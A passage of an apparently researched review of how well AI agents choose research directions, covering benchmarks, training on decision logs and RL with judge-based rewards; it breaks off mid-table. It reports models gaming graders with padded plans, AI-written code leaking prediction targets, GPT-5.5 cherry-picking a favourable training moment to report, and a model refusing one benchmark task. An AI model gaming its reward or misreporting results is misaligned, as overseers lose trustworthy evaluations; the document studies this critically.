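A more direct check is to carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a human expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers did not know which source their idea came from, and they could change details such as the dataset but not the method itself. They spent an average of 103 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

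Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an overall score of 5.38 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.60. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 3.41 and the human ideas 3.97. With only 43 projects, this final difference is too small to be statistically significant. But the AI's scores fell by about 2.0 points and the human scores by about 0.6, and the difference between those drops is significant.

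The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they read only an idea, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would then be interesting. When they saw results, they noticed that some methods barely beat a simple baseline, cost too much to run or had not been compared with strong alternatives. The AI also tended to propose studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those projects and found the same gap.

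Newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet may propose more workable ideas, but the finding about the reviewers is likely to last longer. Their scores before and after execution correlated only weakly in most cases, and the AI ideas that had excited them most tended to be somewhat less exciting once executed. A model could therefore learn to predict expert opinion perfectly and still be poor at picking research that succeeds.

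### What a given accuracy is worth

A few points of accuracy on pairs of proposals may seem unimportant, but they make a large difference when an agent has to pick one idea out of many. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A judge gives each idea a score, also normally distributed, whose correlation with true quality is r. If r is 0 the scores are noise, and if r is 1 they are perfect. When the judge compares two random ideas, it picks the better one with probability

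1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula follows from comparing the difference in quality between the two ideas with the difference in their scores. Both differences are normally distributed, and their correlation is again r. They behave like the positions of one random point along two directions, where the cosine of the angle between the directions is r. The judge is wrong when the positions have opposite signs, which happens with probability arccos(r)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

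An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. When the judge picks the idea it scores highest out of ten random ones, that score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The idea's quality is on average r times as many standard deviations above the mean. The table applies this to the accuracies from TASTE.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | r | Average quality of the pick from ten, in standard deviations above the mean |
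|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' first scores | 53% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark | 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Researchers after discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Researchers on the benchmark | 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 |

A pick at 0.48 beats about 68% of all ideas, and one at 1.15 beats about 88%. Generating more ideas closes little of this gap, because the highest score rises very slowly as the pool grows. The 60% judge would need to choose from about 6,000 ideas to match what the 77% judge gets from ten. The exact figure depends on the extreme tails of the bell curve, but better judgment would help more than a longer list under any similar distribution.

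The example assumes that the labels measure true quality, but they are only expert opinions. If those opinions correlate 0.5 with true quality, and the judge has no other information about it, every gain in the table halves. Work by Si and colleagues suggests that the actual correlation may well be low.

Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs in which a confident researcher considered one proposal clearly better, and such pairs are easier to judge than two ideas drawn at random. The 60% and 77% figures are therefore probably too high for everyday use, as the first row of the table suggests. Fable 5's figure is also very uncertain. If its true accuracy were 50%, its pick would be no better than a random one, and at 70% the pick would be about 0.90 standard deviations above the mean.

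### When the model has to supply the options

In all these tests, the models judge options that someone else wrote, whereas a researcher has to come up with them. Taste-Bench presents two directions, one of which is known to have turned out better, and the models in TASTE and *TastyBench* compare finished descriptions of projects. In two benchmarks from October 2026, the models had to propose experiments themselves, and someone else ran them.

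*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but never writes the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on a single GPU. The 24 human experts who set the standard used the same coding agent and had the same budget of 40 GPU hours. A model scores 2 if it reaches the best expert's result in half the GPU time. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one and scored 2.3 on the other seven, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

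The best model designed experiments more efficiently, on average, than the best human experts, despite the poor results at decision forks. Feedback probably explains the difference. Each task in *TasteVal* has a fixed goal and a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, so a bad idea quickly shows up in the score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data in four tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if the models rely on the score to correct their judgment.

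The tasks also did not require new methods. A model that searched the literature found no entirely new component in 540 of the models' final submissions. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the test does not show whether either group could have invented a new method. One weakness did resemble the Princeton results. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

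*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) also left the choice of question to the agents. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. They predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how much each deserved to be run. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. Including the low-ranked ones matters because researchers normally never learn what their rejected options would have shown.

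The agents were better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. Three auditing models and two that searched for earlier work judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choice was the experiment that the auditors rated most valuable in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that an agent had written down first matched the auditors' top choice about as often. The proposals mostly stayed close to the paper, with 44% matching lists of obvious follow-ups and only 5% opening a new direction. All these labels come from models that may share the agents' preferences, and no human researchers did the same task for comparison.

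The agents in *rTaste* also stopped after their first five proposals and never saw the results, so they did not have to respond to a failure. In *TasteVal*, the agents did respond to results, but the problem and the measure of success were fixed. The Princeton agents failed at a stage between these two, when their opening ideas had not worked and they needed a new approach. A model could answer every Taste-Bench question correctly and still never think of the better direction by itself.

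## Training on recorded decisions and their outcomes

Published papers give a model few examples of research decisions and their outcomes, because they leave out most of what the researchers tried and dropped. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) says that a literature with too few failed experiments "under-teaches falsification". *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) says that even successful papers seldom record how the researchers noticed an anomaly, reframed the question and designed a follow-up. A model trained on such papers rarely sees anyone abandon an idea at the right moment, which may partly explain why the agents in the Princeton test were so bad at doing so.

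Failed attempts can be useful training data. Bisht and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on a laboratory's records, including unpublished records of failed chemical syntheses. The model chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did.

Research papers leave out a large part of the work behind them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. A paper about the best solution would mention almost none of those failed runs.

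Some research decisions can be recovered from Git, a system many researchers use to store each saved change to a program with its date. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, started from about 15,000 NeurIPS papers, looked for their code, and had a language model group the changes into research decisions, such as switching to another dataset. Only 599 projects, about 4% of the papers, had a usable history. These projects contained 13,271 decisions, of which their researchers later abandoned 11.5% and replaced 12.1%. The collection omits projects that failed altogether, because it starts from published papers.

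### How hindsight supplies the labels

Agents' logs are easier to collect, and the recorded outcomes can label the better direction at a decision fork. Pan and colleagues used the 390 software engineering forks in Taste-Bench to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They split the forks into two halves of 195, keeping all forks from the same task together. They trained a separate student on each half and tested it on the other.
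2. They showed one copy of the model, the teacher, the record up to the fork, the two directions and a note revealing which direction had succeeded. The teacher wrote out its reasoning and made a choice. In the 639 texts that the team kept, it chose correctly 638 times.
3. They showed another copy, the student, the same material without the note, and trained it to predict the teacher's text word by word.
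4. They let the student write its own reasoning about the training forks, then trained only its final choice on the correct answers, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate.

In step 3, the training compares the two copies' predictions at each word. If the teacher gives the next word w a probability of p(w) and the student gives it q(w), the loss is

Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w)),

summed over all possible next words. The loss is zero where the predictions agree. If only two words are possible, and the teacher gives one of them 90% while the student gives it 30%, the loss is about 0.79. Most words are about equally predictable with or without the note. The student therefore learns mainly from the places where knowing the outcome changes the reasoning, such as a sentence that brings up a detail against the more tempting option.

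Training on the correct answers alone would have been simpler, but the model could have memorised them without learning why one direction is better. The 195 two-way answers hold at most 195 bits of information, while Pan and colleagues adjusted 79.7 million numbers in the model. Written reasoning provides far more guidance per fork and connects the choice to evidence in the record. This argument is plausible, but the team did not report results for a student trained only on answers. The test on unseen tasks is also essential because a teacher given the answer may write reasoning that justifies it with evidence that doesn't support it.

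On the forks used for training, the share of correct answers rose from 48.6% to 92.9%, but much of that increase could be memorization. The table shows the results on forks from tasks the student had never seen.

| Scoring rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both orders of the options | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct in a single order, on average | 42.7% | 62.4% |
| Correct after combining both orders into one choice | 53.1% | 73.6% |

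The student equals GLM-5.2 and slightly exceeds Claude Opus 5 by Taste-Bench's usual both-orders standard. The gain is just as large when scoring combines the two orders, which largely cancels any preference based on an option's position, so greater consistency alone does not explain the gain. Training took about two hours for each half on a single GPU.

### How far the result reaches

The two halves share no tasks, but they draw on the same 11 code repositories, and two of these, Ansible and Open Library, supply 145 of the 390 forks. Some of what the student learned may apply only to those projects. About two thirds of the forks are detours, where an agent first took the wrong direction. The student could have learned to avoid the tempting option in general, which would raise its score here but hurt it on ordinary decisions, where the tempting option is often right. Pan and colleagues also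 left the 112 research forks out of training and did not report the student's accuracy on them.

They did test whether the student's judgment helps an agent finish tasks. In 41 tasks it had not trained on, the student judged 77 of the 98 known forks correctly. The team turned each judgment into a note that described the situation, the direction to avoid and the direction to take. An untrained copy of the same 27-billion-parameter model then attempted the tasks. It succeeded on 14.6% without notes, 33.7% with the student's notes and 39.0% with notes that were always correct.

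The notes came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so besides judgment they contained information about where the difficulties lay and what the options were. One note identified the test assertion that the agent would have to replace. Notes with mediocre judgment might therefore have helped too. The team did not report a comparison with notes written by the untrained model, which picks the right direction at about 53% of the forks. The 41 tasks also came from a pool in which a single decision had clearly affected the outcome, so the benefit on typical tasks is probably smaller. A new research project also has no earlier runs from which to extract the forks.

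### Training on complete experiments

Training on forks gives a model no practice at coming up with new approaches, which the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues struggled to do. A log of a whole experiment at least shows where the options came from.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected 350 logs of agents training language models for tasks such as mathematics and coding. They kept a log only if the agent had closed more than half of the gap between the raw model and its developer's own tuned version. GLM-5.3, an open model, then judged whether each decision in the logs was sound given the information the agent had at the time, and marked 7.6% of them as faulty. The team then trained GLM-5.3 on the logs. They left passages connected to a faulty decision in as context but did not train the model to imitate them.

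The test was PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model. GLM-5.3's score rose from 36.6 to 45.6 after training on the complete logs, and to 48.2 when the team excluded the faulty decisions. The best published agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 53.7. The training data overlaps with HumanEval, one of PostTrainBench's six tests, but HumanEval accounts for about 0.5 of the 11.7 points gained. Nearly half of the gain comes from HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions.

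Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the recorded experience, before good decisions were sorted from bad ones. The sorting also seems to have helped, since excluding a similar amount of text by a different rule lowered the score to 43.2. But every project in this data had an automatic score, and the selection removed the projects that failed. The remaining data included agents recovering from setbacks within successful projects, but no projects that should have been abandoned.

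Experience can also carry over from one project to another. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well language models predict which changes to a training method would help. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. Experience from three other projects alone reduced the gap between the chosen experiment and the best available one by 78%, compared with having no experience. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or letting a model reason for longer.

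### Training on the record of science

Published papers do contain many examples of one kind of research decision, what to build on earlier work. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turned this decision into a prediction task. For each of about 17,800 papers, a language model identified two earlier papers whose ideas the new paper combined, and it extracted the resulting insight. The model being trained then had to propose that insight from summaries of the two earlier papers.

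The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,335 language-processing papers from before July 2023 and tested it on 7,504 later papers from many fields. They tried training the model to imitate the real insights, with and without added reasoning, and also tried RL. In RL, the model wrote eight proposals for each pair of papers, and a judge model rewarded similarity to the real insight. A different judge scored the test outputs from 1 to 10.

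| Model | Average similarity to the real insight |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of the insights | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation with added reasoning | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL (GIANTS-4B) | 5.97 |

A stronger model that already knew the insight wrote the added reasoning, much like the teacher in Pan and colleagues' method. Yet adding this reasoning improved on plain imitation by only 0.04 points. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that hindsight reasoning may help a model less in producing an idea than in choosing one.

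RL helped much more, including in fields absent from the training data. But a score of 5 or 6 means a partial match that misses at least one core mechanism, and part of the gain may come from learning how such insights are usually worded. The task is also easier than real research because someone has already picked the right two papers. He-Yueya and colleagues use the Go program AlphaGo as an example. One paper on neural networks that predict promising moves and another on learning through self-play already contain much of the idea behind it.

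Gong and colleagues set a similar task within projects. They gave a model one to three of a project's early decisions and had it predict the next one, and a judge scored the match from 0 to 4. Without help, a small Gemini model averaged 1.33. Written lessons from the histories of 19 other projects raised this to 1.62, while lessons from finished papers left it at 1.33. When the team shuffled the order of the decisions before extracting the lessons, nearly all the benefit disappeared. These results are direct evidence that a project's history contains useful information that the paper leaves out.

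The team also trained Qwen3-8B on the decisions, first by imitation and then by RL, which raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51. The new score is still well under half of the maximum, and a decision that matches the recorded one is not necessarily good. The researchers themselves later dropped or replaced almost a quarter of the recorded decisions.

### Training on one researcher's preferences

Researchers disagree about which ideas are worth pursuing, so a model could instead learn one person's taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each propose one idea per request. Two PhD-level researchers and three other language models rated all 2,000 ideas. For each rater, the team trained a reward model to predict that rater's ratings, then used it in RL to train Qwen3-8B to generate ideas the rater would like.

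The table shows how often three of the reward models ranked two ideas in the same order as a rater, on requests held out from training. Random guessing would match the rater half the time.

| Rater whose preferences the model predicts | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% |

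A few hundred requests were enough to predict a person's ratings fairly well. The two people's ratings also matched each other much more closely than they matched Claude Haiku's, so a model trained on another model's ratings may learn little about what researchers want. But the five models that proposed the ideas differed greatly in ability, so a reward model could do well partly by recognising the style of the strongest one.

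The generated ideas are less impressive. One researcher preferred their own model's idea to one from GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Either result could easily be chance. The three language models preferred ideas from models trained to their taste in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons. Optimizing for a learned preference alone also worked poorly. When the team removed separate checks on qualities such as feasibility and faithfulness to the literature, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the raters, preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of an idea are a poor guide to how it will turn out.

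### Fashion, and the records still missing

Training on papers or preferences can teach a model what is fashionable instead of what is good. GIANTS would give a low score to an excellent idea that nobody published, and TIGER would do the same to one that the rater failed to appreciate. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and other scientists rejected the finding for years before it led to a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed it too. They also found that 12 leading models from four providers tended to propose similar hypotheses, and training them all on the same record could make this worse. Labels based on outcomes avoid much of the problem, but they exist only for directions that somebody has tried.

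Better records are becoming easier to collect. Liu and colleagues note that researchers now do much of their work in conversation with coding agents, so the logs include dead ends and changes of plan without extra effort. Each time a researcher rejects or revises an agent's suggestion, the log records an example of human judgment. The companies that run the agents and the laboratories that use them hold most of these logs. The leading AI companies are probably best placed to train on such records, since they also have years of their own internal experiments, including the failures. Paper notebooks in other laboratories are harder to use, and Bisht and colleagues note that experienced scientists never write down some of what they know, such as when a result looks too clean.

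More records of failure will not always help. Liu and colleagues gave agents a structured history of earlier failed attempts at five RE-Bench tasks. The history sped up the agents' progress, but it could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond what others had tried.

A company could also produce the missing forks deliberately, by running the same open-ended project twice from one decision onwards and making a different choice each time. At the Princeton test's budget of $3,000 per run for model calls, 500 such pairs would cost up to $3 million, plus the GPUs. A large AI company could easily afford that. Deciding which run in each pair turned out better would be harder. In software engineering, a test suite does this automatically, but here someone would have to judge a thousand research papers.

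## Reinforcement learning when no automatic check exists

A language model could score a thousand papers in a few hours. If the scores were reliable, a company could use them as the reward in RL as well as to label past decisions. RL has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker supplies the reward. Such a check takes little enough compute to run millions of times, returns the same result each time and is hard to pass without solving the task.

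Several of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer to a math problem scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The correct attempts then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.

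Only score differences within the group affect training, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every attempt does no harm, but the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Random errors slow training. If a judge picks the better of two attempts 60% of the time, training moves the model in the wrong direction the other 40% of the time, and the net effect is a fifth of what a perfect judge would give. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because training reinforces whatever earns undeserved points.

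### The gap between writing research and judging it

In Kirgis and colleagues' two failed projects, the agents could not write a good paper, but their AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections. This suggests a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that models are better at judging research than at producing it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a reliable verifier "could drive quick progress using reinforcement learning". But they add that both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol produced another weak paper and more rejections, so it does not show whether the reviewers would accept a good paper.

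For RL, these reviewers would have to do more than reject papers correctly. They would have to rank several attempts by the same agent at the same question, even if all of them fall short of publication. Ten rounds of "weak reject" don't provide that ranking. The agent referees on alphaXiv also give some reason for doubt. When they saw only the text, they objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to faulty ones, so a reward based on their objections would barely have favoured the corrections. Of the twelve collaborators the Princeton team surveyed, half expected the agent to criticise its own work productively, while several thought it would find flaws in the details but misjudge the novelty. An easy first test would be to give the same AI reviewers the original authors' papers and see whether they score them higher.

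Developers can also widen the gap by giving the judge information that the writer lacks, such as how other researchers received a paper, what its authors learned, or what happened when someone ran the experiment.

### Citations as the reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They first trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers had more citations. They then used it as the reward model to train another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas.

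The Judge was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but one had fewer citations, by at least 8 and at least 30%. About 83% of the pairs came from physics. The Judge read the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. It earned a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A program can easily check this prediction, although no program can check scientific merit.

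The table shows the percentage accuracy of the version based on Qwen3-30B, which did best on the main test (first row). A prediction counts as correct only if the model made it with the two papers in either order.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations in mathematics, trained only on computer science | 79.9 | 83.3 |
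| Citations in physics, trained only on computer science | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 78.1 | 86.3 |

What the Judge learned therefore carries over to later papers and other fields. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, and it beat the Judge in computer science by 87.5% to 83.5%. Training brought a small open model up to a level a leading model had already reached.

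These figures are surprisingly good compared with *TastyBench*, where leading models' rankings were almost unrelated to citations. Two differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. *TastyBench* removes results from its summaries, whereas the abstracts the Judge reads usually include them. *TastyBench* also compares papers on a single topic, many of which presumably have similar citation counts, while in the Judge's main test one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. The Judge may be better at predicting the reception of finished work than at choosing which project to start.

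One objection is that famous authors and fashionable topics attract citations regardless of merit. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and 245 pairs matched closely by topic. The improvement from training persisted, at 8.3 to 11.8 points. The transfer to ICLR review scores also weakens the objection, since reviewers score a submission before it receives most of its citations. Still, reviewers may share the tastes of the researchers who later cite the work, and neither test covers ideas that a field takes years to appreciate.

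The evidence for the second stage is weaker. Scientific Thinker generated several follow-up ideas from the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper. A 4-billion-parameter version of the Judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of eight, an idea that beat five of the other seven would receive a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

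By majority vote, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's final ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the papers, and for 83.0% of papers from after the training period. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the model with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on citations, the figures were still 73.0% and 70.5%. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on citations. Part of it may come from learning to write proposals that language models like. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment cannot show how large that part is.

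### Rubrics extracted from papers

A rubric breaks a judgment into requirements that a grader can check one at a time. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, produced rubrics automatically from 6,872 machine-learning papers. For each paper, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced and listed ten requirements for a good plan to solve it. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, saw only the problem and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric and a summary of the paper's solution. The reward was the share of requirements that the plan met without breaking any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

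One of the problems was to improve the instructions that language models read before using a software tool. Some of its requirements repeated the question, such as the requirement that the method be fully automatic. Others came from the paper, such as deciding when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. Checking whether a plan contains a stopping rule is much easier than thinking of including one, so even a copy of the same model could provide useful feedback.

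Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts compare the model's plans for 100 problems from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each problem, and the study took 225 hours.

| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
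| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The trained model planned more thoroughly, but its plans were more complicated and harder to carry out. Nobody carried them out, and Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of an untested idea are a weak substitute for testing it.

RL did much better here than imitation. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model to reproduce the papers' solutions, the share of requirements it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to as much as 29.7%. Summaries of the papers' own solutions met only 24.1%, less than the best RL result. They attribute this to vague summaries, but it is also a reason to worry that a plan can satisfy a rubric by mentioning everything on it. They suggest that RL mainly elicited planning ability the model already had. Consistent with this,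 training on medical problems improved scores on machine-learning problems by 15%.

### Faraday and the reward for a whole experiment

The company Inherent has applied rubrics to experiments that an agent actually runs. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce published findings. Faraday receives a paper with one results figure removed, and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate the figure. Papers omit many details, and the original experiment is often too large for this budget, so Faraday has to decide what a faithful smaller version would be. It can delegate the coding to OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, a far larger model.

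The team trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held back 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then judged Faraday's work, with access to the original figure, the code and the full record of what Faraday did. It scored how closely the result matched the figure, how well it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment really tested that claim, how well Faraday used its budget, and scientific integrity.

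A single score at the end of an hour does not show which decisions earned it. The judge therefore also gave each turn k a weight u_k, and the training multiplied the advantage by that weight. If turn k contains n_k tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the weights satisfy

Σ u_k n_k = Σ n_k,

so important turns gain influence at the expense of the others and the total stays the same. Most of the credit went to early and middle turns, and turns that delegated work to Codex got more than others. When Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 training steps.

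Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks. Its average score there was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. On the tasks it had trained on, it beat both models 73% of the time. The team had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times using the judge's feedback, but this closed little of the gap. That is good evidence that RL taught Faraday something that instructions alone did not bring out of GPT-5.5.

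However, these scores come from the same kind of judge that provided the reward. The judge's rankings agreed with researchers' rankings at a Kendall's τ of 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Two researchers agreed with each other at 0.30. If there are no ties, the judge put about 60% of pairs in the same order as the researchers did, and two researchers agreed on about 65%. The team had chosen tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

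In another comparison, researchers ranked attempts by all three systems without knowing which system had produced each one. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, where chance would give about 14. All 41 rankings involved Faraday attempts that the judge had already placed well ahead, so the result supports the judge's preference when the margin is large but does not show that researchers prefer Faraday's work on average.

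### Measured results as the reward

A research idea can be scored by running it and measuring the result, without asking for an opinion. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs them and returns a score. They applied it to two problems, which were to train a small language model to the lowest possible loss in 25 minutes and to find a better way to teach mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used the scores to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, and gave a reward of zero when the code failed.

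The average reward rose, but the best ideas did not get better. The model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter. This happened because standard RL optimizes the average reward, even though research depends heavily on the best result. Suppose a safe idea always produces 50% accuracy, while an ambitious one fails to run half the time and otherwise produces 70%. The ambitious idea averages 35%, so RL steers the model towards the safe one. But a researcher who can try ten ambitious ideas and keep the best would almost certainly reach 70%.

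Evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged and adds the results of earlier ideas to its input, did find better solutions, raising accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. But the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the method.

Measuring results also takes a lot of compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same RL experiment, reports that one batch of ideas occupied 256 GPUs for the mathematics problem and 1,024 for the other. At 25 minutes per run, the larger batch takes about 430 GPU-hours, even though the models are tiny by current standards. In their 2025 study, Si and colleagues suggested using less compute by training a model to predict how an idea will turn out and using its predictions as the reward. This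 would require many records of ideas that people or agents had tried, including the failures that papers leave out.

### Learning to please the judge

The longer a model trains against a grader, the more it can exploit the grader's mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this by having Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, score the plans as training went on. Claude's scores and the frozen grader's rose together for about 120 steps, after which only the grader's kept rising. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. On cost and effort, the grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. The human experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's scores were more accurate.

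The team used the model from step 100, before the scores diverged. It had also limited plans to 750 words, because plans had kept getting longer in early runs. These precautions worked well enough for the experts to prefer the trained model, so such training can still be useful even though gaming limits how far it can go. Checking the judge is harder when a company trains its most capable model, because no stronger model exists to do it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would then have to do the checking, and the team's single expert comparison took 225 hours.

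Falck and colleagues argue that a judge may be harder to game than an automatic check. A developer has to write the check in advance, and the model can search for a loophole in it, while a judge that reads the whole record afterwards can notice tricks that nobody foresaw. Automatic checks do have loopholes. While Si, Yang and colleagues were building their system, AI-written code repeatedly let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict, until the team changed the test. But there is little evidence that judges do better. Faraday only roughly matched Claude on scientific integrity. The Faraday team averaged three verdicts for each attempt, which reduces random errors but not a bias that all three share.

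### Whether any of this teaches recovery

A reward for written ideas cannot teach an agent to recover from failed experiments, because the attempt ends before any experiment is run. Scientific Thinker and the research planner are trained to propose opening ideas, the step where the agents in the Princeton test needed the least help. The system that ran its ideas has the same limitation in RL, because each idea receives one score and the model never responds to that score within the same attempt.

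Faraday sometimes follows good research practice. One task was to reproduce a 2002 result in which a small neural network learns to generate a precisely timed signal. The network failed to learn at first, and Codex began to construct the network by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working without Faraday, chose starting values that steered its network towards the answer and picked a favourable moment in training to report. In a different task, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5's best attempt measured only once. Falck and colleagues selected these examples from the attempts where Faraday had the largest advantage, so the examples do not show how often it behaves this way.

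Replication also makes it easier to learn to recover from failures. The team chose well-known, highly cited papers, so a working approach almost always exists and persistence usually succeeds. In the detector project, by contrast, the first signals the agent tried really did not work, and it needed another idea. To test Faraday beyond replication, the team had Claude invent 20 task variants with a new dataset or a different claim. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but nobody has compared the judge's verdicts on such tasks with those of human researchers.

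Falck and colleagues estimate that the main AI conferences could supply about 36,000 replication tasks a year. Some of those results would not replicate. The judge would then have to recognise an honest negative finding, but these cases would at least give the agent practice in deciding when to stop. To learn what to try next, the agent would need tasks in which a reasonable first approach fails and a different one succeeds. Such tasks could come from the project histories that Gong and colleagues recovered from Git, which include decisions that the projects' researchers later dropped or replaced. The judge could see what those researchers eventually did, while the agent would have to find a working approach itself.

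## What better scaffolds can and cannot repair

Training a new model takes months, while a developer can change a scaffold in an afternoon. If the scaffold caused most of the failures in the Princeton test, agents could soon do much better at open-ended research without any new training. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, suspected that the scaffold was responsible, because dividing up a budget, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough looked like properties of the agent's "executive architecture", not of the model alone.

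The Princeton scaffold already had parts for most of these jobs. The table shows the failure each part could prevent and what the agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did with that part.

| Part of the scaffold | Failure it could prevent | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
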